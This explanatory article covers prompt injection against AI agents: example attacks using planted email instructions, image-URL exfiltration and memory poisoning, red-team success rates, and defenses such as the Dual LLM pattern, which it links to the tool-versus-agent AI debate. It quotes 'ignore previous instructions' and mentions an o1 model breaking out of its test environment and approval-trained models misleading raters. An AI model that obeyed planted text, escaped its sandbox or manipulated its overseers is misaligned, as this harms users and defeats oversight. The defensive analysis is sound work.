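# Prompt injection defenses and the return toward tool-like AI agents

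## What prompt injection is and why filtering has not settled it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read as data, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that choose and take a series of actions through software tools for a user. An agent with access to a mailbox can send messages as well as read them, so a hidden instruction can do more damage than it could in a chatbot that only writes summaries.

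Developers first tried to filter out such instructions or train models to ignore them. Several have since restricted the agent itself by fixing its steps in advance, hiding outside text from the model that acts, asking a person to approve each action, or cutting the agent off from private data or the open internet. These restrictions move agents partway back toward an older proposal to build AI as a tool that presents an answer or a plan and leaves the decision and the action to a person.

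### One stream of text

An agent works in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides into six steps, two of them optional. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the user's request. It may then fetch documents from a database, and it may write out some reasoning. Next it generates a tool call, a request to run specific software with specific settings. Ordinary software executes the call. The result goes into the model's context, all the text on which the model bases its next output, and the loop starts again.

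A user might ask an assistant to read a colleague's latest email and add the action items to a to-do list. The model first generates a call that searches the mailbox. The mail software returns the email, and its text is added to the context alongside the user's request. The model then picks out the action items and generates a call that adds them to the list. But the colleague may not have written the whole email. They may have forwarded a thread that includes an outsider's message, or an attacker may have taken over their account. The email could then contain a line telling the assistant to forward the user's recent invoices to an outside address. Untrusted content is text that someone other than the user or developer could have written or altered, so this email is untrusted even though it came from a colleague's account.

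In this example, a rule to disregard every imperative sentence in the email would make the task impossible. An action item is itself an instruction ("send the revised budget to finance by Friday"), and the user has asked the assistant to write those instructions down.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a field intended for data. Programs can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. As David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be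 worse)* in December 2025, for the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers mark where the user's words end and a tool's output begins, but models give these labels little weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a passage and found that style counts for more than the label. A model is therefore more likely to obey a command in a web page if the command sounds like something a user would write. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data from an agent, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the model's confusion about the source was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

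### What an attacker can gain

Broadly, an attacker can steal data or act in the user's name, and one email can attempt both. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) imagines a message that asks someone's assistant to forward all password-reset emails to the sender and delete them from the inbox. In Fortune, Nolan (2025) gives the example of hidden text on a web page that leads an agent to drain a bank account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware, which would give the attacker a foothold on the machine.

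To steal data, an attacker needs a way to get it out, and there are many. An agent can send the data by email, or load an image from the attacker's website with the stolen text in the image's address. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of such a channel, private data and untrusted content. He also lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated the attack between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. By his account, the vendors fixed almost all of these quickly, usually by closing the channel that let data out. These fixes presumably left the models about as likely to follow planted instructions as before.

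People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model out of its safety rules, for instance to get a recipe for napalm. A successful jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor. In the kind of prompt injection at issue here, the user is the victim and a third party supplies the text. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem. The confusion also hides a difference in remedies. Cutting off an agent's access to the user's mailbox protects the mailbox from prompt injection, but it doesn't stop someone from getting a napalm recipe through jailbreaking.

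### Filters and the attacker who tries again

A probabilistic defense lowers the chance of a successful attack without ruling it out. Examples include training a model to rank the user's words above retrieved text and using a classifier to scan incoming text for suspicious passages. A deterministic defense is a rule that ordinary software enforces in the same way whatever the model has read. If the mail software blocks all messages to addresses outside the company, the to-do list assistant cannot forward invoices to a stranger, even if the instructions in an email lead it to try.

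Someone still has to choose the right rule. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, has described attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker, because the commands the attack needed were already on the list (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). A list of forbidden phrases gives only probabilistic protection, even though ordinary software applies it, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways.

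Researchers usually compare defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack and banking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that in each test an agent gets a legitimate task from the user and, while doing it, encounters data that contains an attacker's task. The attack success rate is the share of these attacks in which the agent completes the attacker's task. An agent that did nothing would have a rate of zero, so AgentDojo also measures how well agents do their legitimate work, as Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* page explains.

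Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks "very much a failing grade" by the standards of web security, because attackers can retry. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.05, an attacker has better than even odds after 14 attempts. A filter that stops 99% of attacks raises that to about 69 attempts, which is still a small number of emails to send.

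Independence is a strong assumption, but measurements can test it. The security firm Gray Swan attacked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. The Decoder's *Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts. The table compares these rates with the formula's predictions, which are based on the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | Filter that stops 95% | Filter that stops 99% | Opus 4.5, predicted | Opus 4.5, measured |
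|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The formula fits the results well at ten attempts but poorly at 100. CAISI saw the same flattening in success rates when it ran five attacks 25 times each against an older Claude model. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of working, success would have been almost certain. This is probably because some attacks work nearly every time and others almost never do, so repeating the weak ones adds little.

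That is less reassuring than it seems, because an attacker can drop the hopeless attacks and vary the promising ones. An attacker can also send one email to many people. If the email succeeds against 1% of assistants on average and goes to 100,000 of them, the expected number of hijacked assistants is 1,000, whether or not the outcomes are correlated.

More seriously, a figure like 95% applies only to the particular set of attacks tested. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best one succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks of this kind to defeat 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% for most. Most of those defenses had originally reported rates near zero.

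Models have improved a good deal since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the share of indirect injections that failed in the company's automated tests rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about one-eighteenth as many succeeded. On a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% against the previous model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports even lower rates for Anthropic's model, with no successes in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's general test.

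These are large gains, and they may be enough for an assistant that handles nothing very sensitive. They do not show that a determined attacker would fail. Gray Swan's attacks against Astra came from competitions held months before the model's release, so nobody had designed them for it, and OpenAI's internal test uses the same family of automated attacker that the company uses in training. Even if the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of what an agent will meet, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%.

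Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that in a graphical interface with safeguards on, attackers succeeded in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* analyses a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Attackers succeeded at least once against every model, though far more often against some than others.

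### Containing the attacks that succeed

Early injections were blunt commands, and models have learned to ignore many of them. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. It includes a real example from 2025, similar to the to-do list example. The email follows up on some restructuring materials and lists "a few action items", one of which is to find an employee's name and address. Further down, it says that any assistant has full authorization to submit those details to a compliance system, at an address the attacker supplied. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

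Such an email contains little that a filter could flag. Classifying it as malicious requires knowing that no such compliance system exists. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI borrows from the way businesses manage human staff. A customer-support worker who can issue refunds will eventually meet a customer who lies convincingly, so the employer caps refunds in software and flags odd requests. Similarly, OpenAI looks for pairs of a source, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a separate check is designed to detect this and block the transmission or show the user the data and ask for confirmation. OpenAI still relies heavily on training, and says that most attacks it knows of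 fail because the model refuses.

The comparison with staff understates the risk from agents, because every copy of an agent runs the same model. A story that fools one support worker may not fool the next, but an attack that works on one copy may work on the others. Some families of attacks in CAISI's competition data even carried over from one company's model to another's.

Both the NCSC and OpenAI doubt that prompt injection can be eliminated. David C wrote in the NCSC article that it may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI said in the same month that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted in Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*.

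*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (June 2026) supports the same conclusion with a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same form and do not enforce a separation between them. The proof leaves open how rare successful attacks could become, and it does not cover future architectures that keep the two apart, which the paper recommends building.

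The newest official advice is a set of interim recommendations that the NCSC issued on 20 August 2026 for organisations that run agents, after several incidents in which AI models had taken unsanctioned actions. According to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026), the agency warned against relying solely on safeguards built into a model, because attackers can bypass them. It advised organisations to first work out how much autonomy an agent needs, then give it access only to the resources its task requires and block network connections by default where possible.

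## The case for tool AI and the replies to it

The NCSC's advice to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before deploying it resembles a proposal that Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made in 2012, years before language-model agents existed. The proposal appeared in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, his assessment of a small research charity that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute expected someone eventually to build an AI far more intelligent than any person. It thought such an AI would pursue some goal and people would be unable to stop it, so the institute wanted to work out beforehand which goal would be safe to give it.

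Karnofsky put the chance that this would end in disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument that the goal was safe. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and he proposed building advisory tools instead.

### Displaying a plan and carrying it out

His example was Google Maps. The software scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the advice.

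In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent share their first step. Both calculate the action *A* that would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*:

*A* = argmax over *a* of *P*(*a* | *D*)

The agent then executes *A*, while the tool shows *A* to a person, along with its probable intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. The tool may misjudge a question and rank a bad option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect trickery, since nothing in its instructions rewards it for misleading anyone. He also thought tools were easy to build, because in almost all software the programmer can separate calculating from executing and leave the executing out.

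Karnofsky's point holds for today's agents, because separate software executes the model's tool calls. A developer who removes that software and shows each call to the user instead has built something close to Karnofsky's tool AI.

Karnofsky proposed tool AI as a cautious starting point, with more autonomy to follow in one domain at a time. Developers could drop particular review steps once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. One objection was that a tool might need more data than its data set *D* contains, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that the tool could propose what to collect and let a person decide.

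### What a person's approval achieves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied later that year that "show the user a plan" sounds much safer in English than it would look in code. The programmer has to define a good explanation, perhaps as one that brings the user's beliefs closer to the truth. The program would then have to model the user, predict the effect of each possible explanation and choose among them. It would be optimising its effect on the user's mind, and a small error in the definition could make it manipulative.

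In an example Yudkowsky adapted from a commenter, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide. The program has succeeded by its own criterion, because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

Even an honest explanation may be useless. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but its reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people would have to approve the plan on faith, because they could not verify just by looking at the sequence that the protein would fold as promised.

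Yudkowsky had used the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, as an example of software whose reasons are hard to make out. The entry was a blend of 107 algorithms. Karnofsky answered in the comments that developers routinely build interfaces that make complicated software understandable, and he guessed that the winning team had done so. Neither had much evidence. Some has since come from the training of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4 on human ratings. Gwern Branwen notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from 2016 with later additions, that the raters easily fell for answers that were fluent but wrong. This suggests that a system trained on people's approval can learn to win approval it doesn't deserve.

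How much this matters depends on the task. A reviewer may need only a glance at the recipient and text to check an outgoing email, but checking a protein takes a laboratory. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strongest for plans that people can't understand and much weaker for ordinary office work, at least while the reviewer is paying attention. He did not claim that tools were no safer, and he admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what a person's approval of an AI's suggestion accomplishes. Designers of permission prompts face a smaller version of the same problem.

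Yudkowsky was more clearly right about ordinary software. Karnofsky had called tools the default, but computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without human approval. People notice the software that makes suggestions because they interact with it directly. However, a fuel controller acts within limits that engineers set in advance, and it does not take instructions from its surroundings.

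### Why tools might not stay tools

Suppose tools are safer. Branwen argues that people will abandon them anyway, because agents will be both more profitable and more intelligent.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how far speeding up one part of a process can speed up the whole. If a person's review takes a fraction *h* of the total time, and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

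1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

This stays below 1/*h* however large *s* becomes. Branwen's example is a trading program in which a human accounts for half the delay, so no improvement in the software can more than double its speed. The human's share of the total time also grows as the AI improves. Suppose an agent works for nine minutes and then waits one minute for approval. If a new model does the work ten times faster, the job takes 1.9 minutes, and more than half of that is waiting.

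Human reviewers can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players picked from moves the program suggested. Branwen writes that from about 2007, wins increasingly came from the opposing human's mistakes, including slips of the mouse. People who rely on a machine can lose the skill needed to check it, and Branwen sees signs that the Americans who oversee military drones are starting to approve decisions without scrutiny.

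A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the tool argument, expressed the worry as a joke in which a program works out a plan for peace on earth, reports it, and asks the user to press Enter. The program is nominally a tool, but nobody expects the user to read the plan.

The chess comparison leaves out prompt injection. A chess program looks at a board that both players can see, and its opponent cannot slip instructions into the position. A person who plays worse chess than the program may still notice that an agent's proposed email to a stranger makes no sense. Amdahl's law also covers only time, not the losses that review prevents. If one proposed action in 10,000 is hostile, each hostile action would cost $50,000, and a reviewer catches half of them, then review is worth $2.50 per action. That would easily pay for a few seconds of attention before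 a bank transfer, though not before every web search. Branwen allows for such exceptions. Regulation, fear of rare disasters and fear of correlated failures "like hacking a drone fleet" could slow the spread of agents, but the pressure to adopt them would remain.

The learning argument is that a system that chooses its own data can learn faster than one that takes whatever data it gets. For example, a program might have to find the point on a line where "no" changes to "yes". With examples drawn at random, it needs about 1/*ε* of them to bring its error down to *ε*. If it picks each example itself, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about log(1/*ε*). For an error of 1%, that is roughly 100 examples against seven. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo started by predicting the moves in recorded human games, and became superhuman only by playing against itself.

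Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool, and it does better than a tool when acting helps.

Both parts of the argument need qualifying. Many of the actions Branwen lists, such as choosing the next example or adjusting the learning rate, happen while engineers are designing or training a system. A company can train a model by letting it act in simulations and then sell it as an adviser. The argument is stronger when a system chooses its sources while it works. A research assistant that can follow links will often beat one confined to a fixed set of documents, but following links also exposes it to pages that attackers have written.

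As Branwen says, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. A successful prompt injection defeats that restraint. An extra option, which never hurts a perfect decision-maker, may therefore hurt a system that strangers can steer.

Other writers have described further ways a tool could become an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when a person asks a capable AI for the most efficient plan, the AI itself is an especially useful resource the person already has, so the best plan may be to put it in charge of the work. This would still be only a suggestion, but a busy person might well accept it.

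Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book on the dangers of advanced AI in 2025. Its online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, argues that developers cannot make their models docile just by wanting to, because training for effectiveness also makes models more driven. It cites an OpenAI model, o1, that broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Software was already executing that model's commands, so the incident does not show that an AI that only gives advice would behave the same way. The supplement also points out that AI companies are making their products more agentic because users want them to, which is harder to answer.

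### Bounded services and the Scientist AI

Two later proposals tried to keep most of the benefits of advanced AI without handing control to one all-purpose agent. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described a future economy of AI services, each with a limited task. A translation service, for example, takes in one text, returns another, and then stops. It might draw on superhuman knowledge of history or psychology, but its task doesn't require planning about the wider world. Drexler's scheme also allows agents, as products that do particular jobs.

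This partly answers Branwen's economic argument. Drexler agreed that competition will push people to hand over decisions that depend on speed, such as missile guidance and financial trading. High-level strategy is different, because an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. A leader short of time could quickly choose one, and a strategy approved in advance can include an immediate response. For these reasons, Drexler expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

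Most office work is less urgent than missile guidance, which requires machine control, and less important than national strategy, which justifies a considered choice among options. Drexler's argument is a good reason for generals and chief executives to stay in charge, but a much weaker reason to expect people to keep approving routine actions such as emails and calendar entries.

Drexler also answered the worry about manipulation, arguing that developers can ask a system for a set of options with their costs, benefits and risks, and need not train it to get any particular option accepted. He conceded that competition might still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

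Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, went further with a design for an AI that has no goals, which they call Scientist AI. One part of it, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. Another part, the inference machine, estimates the probability of an answer *Y* to a question *X* by averaging over those theories:

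*P*(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*Y* | *X*, *T*) · *P*(*T* | *D*)

The sum runs over theories *T*, giving more weight to those that are short and fit the data *D* well. If two theories are equally credible, and one gives a planned action a 40% chance of causing serious harm while the other gives it none, the system should output 20%. An ordinary neural network might rely on only one theory and output zero. Bengio and colleagues would use such estimates to guard conventional agents, blocking any action whose probability of harm exceeds a set threshold.

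They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of actions open to the system), each a matter of degree. They argue that an AI needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear. Their design removes goals and limits affordances to reporting probabilities, so that if one restriction fails, the other still holds.

The design was a research plan when Bengio and colleagues published it. Related methods had worked only with short theories about specialised subjects, and it was unclear whether they would scale up. Bengio and colleagues also pointed out that a user could easily undo the restrictions by asking the system what to do next to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. Today's agents run in much the same loop, so whether an AI is a tool depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. Bengio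 and colleagues wanted legislation and treaties as well as technical safeguards, partly because the restrictions were so easy to undo and partly because they expected competition between companies and between countries to favour more autonomous systems.

### When the danger comes from outside

The debate was mainly about an AI's own goals and the side effects of its plans. In prompt injection, an outsider supplies the goal, so even a fairly weak model with harmless training can cause damage.

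Karnofsky treated the data set *D* as fixed, which answered the objection about data collection, but a fixed data set can still contain text that an attacker wrote. The calculation may then return the attacker's preferred action. An agent will execute that action, but a tool will display it so that a person can object. Separating calculation from execution offers some protection against a threat that Karnofsky's argument did not address.

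The protection is incomplete, because an assistant that only summarises email can still repeat a false claim that a supplier has changed its bank details, and the user may pay the wrong account. Yudkowsky's warning about approving plans on faith applies here too, although the manipulation comes from a third party. Displaying an answer can also itself be an action, because loading an image in the chat window can send private text to an attacker before the user has decided anything.

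Branwen came closer to prompt injection in a footnote about Google Maps, which Karnofsky had used as his example of a safe tool. When the service's directions change the traffic in an area, some of the people affected try to manipulate the service in return. As in prompt injection, outsiders are trying to steer software by changing its input. If they succeed, drivers follow bad directions voluntarily.

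Drexler did not describe prompt injection, but he outlined a defense against it. He argued that opaque AI components are easier to control if developers limit the information that passes between them. A component "cannot transfer information that it does not have", even if it communicates in a hidden code. For example, an email summariser that has never seen the user's passwords cannot leak them.

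That protects secrets, but it does not stop hostile instructions from passing between components. If a French email contains a planted command, an accurate translation service will translate the command into English for the next agent. Developers therefore have to control what the next component may do with the output, as well as giving each component a narrow task.

Bengio and colleagues proposed a system that would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and judge separately whether it is true. It would treat the fake compliance email that OpenAI tested only as evidence that someone had claimed to authorise the assistant. This would help against deception if it worked reliably. However, they intended their guardrail mostly to stop users seeking help with weapons or propaganda, and agents trying to get around it. They planned further defenses for when the system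 is running. A guardrail that reads the same hostile email as the agent could also be attacked.

### Three claims and four measures

Prompt injection offers a way to test three claims in this debate without waiting for superintelligence, because those claims imply predictions about products people already use.

- Tools are safer than agents. If so, taking away an agent's freedom to act should reduce the number of successful attacks or the harm they do, even when the model inside is no better at spotting them.
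- Tools are useful enough to suffice. If so, restricted systems should still complete most of the work that people want from agents, at a tolerable cost in time and money.
- Competition turns tools into agents anyway. If so, companies should loosen restrictions or let users switch them off, even while the security problem remains unsolved.

These claims are largely independent. Karnofsky held that tools are both safer and extraordinarily useful. Branwen's economic argument could be correct even if Karnofsky was right about safety, because a faster product can outcompete a safer one.

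Most products fall somewhere between "tool" and "agent", so those two labels are too coarse for testing the claims. Four measures describe where a product stands.

The first question is whether a developer fixes the steps in advance or the model chooses them as it goes. For prompt injection, the timing of the choice matters most. A model that commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted content gives an attacker less influence than one that revises its plan after every email.

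The system's reach consists of the data it can read, the changes it can make and its outbound channels (any route by which data can get to an outsider). This is close to what Bengio and colleagues call affordances. Reach limits how much damage an attack can do once the model has followed the planted instruction.

The measure closest to Karnofsky's original distinction is whether a person approves the agent's actions. Some products require approval for every step, and others only for consequential actions, which change something or send data out. The number of requests is a poor guide to their quality, however. A user can judge an email from a request that shows its recipient and full text, but not from one that displays only "continue?"

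The last measure is how long the system runs unattended, in minutes or number of actions. A long run gives a mistake or a planted instruction more time to spread before anyone looks. It also saves the most human time, so the economic pressure Branwen describes should affect this measure first.

The measures can point in different directions, as three simple examples show.

| Measure | Map service | Email assistant that asks before sending | Coding agent with no internet access |
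|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the steps | The developer | The model, partly after reading emails | The model, partly after reading files |
| What it can reach | Map and traffic data | The whole mailbox and any email address | One folder of code |
| Whether a person approves actions | The driver makes every turn | Yes, for each message | No, until the work is finished |
| How long it runs unattended | Seconds | Minutes | Hours |

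The coding agent has no direct way to send anyone the user's data, even though it looks the most autonomous when measured by hours or approvals. The email assistant stops to ask, but one careless approval could send a private message to a stranger. The coding agent's limits hold only while its work stays in the folder. If a planted instruction leads it to write a security hole, the finished code carries the attack outside the folder when someone installs the program without noticing.

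## The Dual LLM pattern and five related designs

The email assistant in that comparison uses one model to both read and send messages. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed giving those jobs to two separate models. At the time, Willison thought the best existing defense was to ask the user to approve every risky action, but he expected users to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

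Willison started from rules for any model that reads untrusted content. It must not be able to take actions that an attacker could abuse. If it also handles private data, it must have no way to send data out, not even through a link or an image. An assistant that follows these rules can't do much, so Willison's design applies them to only one of its two models.

### Two models and a controller

The privileged model takes the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content but has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may take it over at any moment. The controller, an ordinary program that connects the two models, runs the tool calls and stores the results as variables with names such as `$VAR1`. It passes only the names to the privileged model.

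The to-do list request comes from Willison's post, where the email is from someone called Julia. Willison works through a simpler request, to summarise the latest email, but the same steps apply.

| Step | What happens | What the privileged model learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The controller passes on the user's request. | The request |
| 2 | The privileged model asks for Julia's latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. | That `$VAR1` exists |
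| 3 | The privileged model asks for the action items in `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. | That `$VAR2` exists |
| 4 | The privileged model asks to add `$VAR2` to the to-do list. The controller fills in the real text and runs the call. | That the call succeeded |

Suppose Julia's email contains the planted line about forwarding invoices to an outsider. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't search the mailbox or send anything. It can only put a bad answer into `$VAR2`. The privileged model never reads the planted line, so the line can't lead it to forward the invoices.

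The attacker can still write on the to-do list. An item such as "pay the supplier's invoice to the new account" would look like something Julia had asked for. The developer also has to treat the list as untrusted from then on. If the next day the user says "do the first thing on my list" and the privileged model reads the list, the planted text reaches the model that has the tools.

An attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware relied on this kind of delay. A document or web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its long-term memory, and that instruction made ChatGPT leak the user's messages in later conversations. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models the attack mathematically. In that model, a rule that blocks outgoing images after the agent reads a web page fails unless it also applies after the agent loads its memory.

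### When the email has to decide

The four steps work because the assistant treats every email the same way, extracting the action items and adding them to the list. But "update my to-do list" could mean more. If Julia writes that the budget is finished, the assistant should tick off the budget. If she proposes a meeting, a calendar entry might be more useful than a to-do item. In these cases, the right tool call depends on text that the privileged model cannot read.

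The assistant could get around this by asking the user each time, but that would bring back the approvals Willison wanted to avoid. Or the quarantined model could write a complete new to-do list, and the controller could swap it in without showing it to the privileged model. A planted instruction could then delete everything on the old list.

The problem is worst in tasks where the agent mostly reacts to what it finds. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on 232 software bugs under an extreme form of separation. The privileged model could read and edit the code, but it received nothing from the bug report, because a stranger might have written it. It fixed none of the bugs. The same model without a defense fixed 61.2%, but it also carried out the attacker's instructions 97% of the time.

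### What the quarantined model may return

Willison's design is less strict than that because it lets the quarantined model return an answer that software can check. If the model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can confirm that the answer is exactly one of them before passing it on. For Julia's email, a developer might allow "new task", "finished task", "meeting" and "nothing to do". An attacker could make the model choose the wrong category, but could not add "forward the invoices" to the options.

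*L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, calculates how much information a quarantined model can pass on. In its example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone can submit. A quarantined model reads each report and answers whether it describes a new fault in a particular component, using one of three permitted words. Each answer therefore carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information, provided that the timing of the call and any failures carry no further information. By the same measure, a 100-character note could carry up to about 657 bits if the writer can use any of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard.

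However, the number of bits in an answer is a poor guide to the damage it can do. A fraudster who controls the one-bit answer to "should I pay this invoice?" can get a fake invoice paid.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends the list of safe answers to include whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. The paper argues that none of these can contain an instruction. The quarantined model can return several values at once, but the design limits how many because a long enough series could spell out a message.

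One test of this approach used a shopping agent that reads customer reviews. The quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. In a calendar agent, the quarantined model reads the other person's emails and returns a list of times from a fixed timetable. Text such as the meeting's location stays in a hidden variable until the controller copies it into the calendar.

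The defense made neither agent less useful. The shopping agent completed 22.4% of its tasks with the defense and 21.8% without it, and the calendar agent completed 91% with it and 90% without. The defense cut the success rate of attacks from 31.7% to zero for the shopping agent and from 63% to zero for the calendar agent. These tasks suited the defense, though, because ratings and meeting times fit easily into numbers and lists. The zero rates also cover only injected commands. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still get the quarantined model to report something false, such as a score of 0 for a good product.

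### Willison's own reservations

Willison called his solution "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The complexity worried him more, because a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection, and each new feature is another chance to make that mistake.

Attackers can also exploit the user. A hijacked quarantined model could encode a private email as a meaningless-looking string, then tell the user to paste it into a website the attacker controls to get a funny picture of a monkey. The controller would display this message like any other. Or an attacker could persuade the user to paste hostile text into a request, which the privileged model would trust because it came from the user.

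The design can also leak private data. Dongol considers an assistant that reads its user's private notes and an email from an outsider, asks the quarantined model to draft a reply from both, and sends the reply. An instruction planted in the email gets the quarantined model to quote the notes. The privileged model, which can't read the reply, sends it as planned, so the outsider gets the notes without injecting a tool call.

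One remedy is to label the notes as private and have software block any outgoing data derived from them. In Dongol's computer-checked analysis, this stops the leak but also blocks the honest reply, because that reply was drafted with the notes available and so carries the same label. In a 2025 update to his post, Willison pointed to CaMeL as a more developed system that addresses a flaw in his proposal. Before CaMeL reads any untrusted data, it locks in the program it will run.

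### Five more ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the Dual LLM pattern and five others. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Willison (2025), in a commentary of the same title, explains the principle with the worst-case assumption that anyone who gets text into a model controls everything the model does next, including its tool calls.

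Dongol later proved a version of this for agents that follow a plan made in advance. If, on first reading untrusted content, the agent permanently loses every tool an attacker could use, an injection cannot reveal anything that the task itself would not have revealed. The proof assumes that each injection consists of a single tool call. It also does not show that the agent remains useful, since an agent forbidden to do anything would meet the same security guarantee.

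The *action-selector* pattern is the simplest. The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot, for example, could fetch a link to the customer's last order or send the customer to the password-change page. The model never reads the order record, so text planted there can't influence it. For the same reason, the chatbot can't answer questions about what the order contains. It also can't help with requests its developers didn't foresee.

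With *plan-then-execute*, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any results. An assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still rewrite the body of the email, which the boss will receive in the user's name.

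This works only if the plan is specific. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a file assistant limited to searching for and moving files could still find sensitive ones and move them to a public drive.

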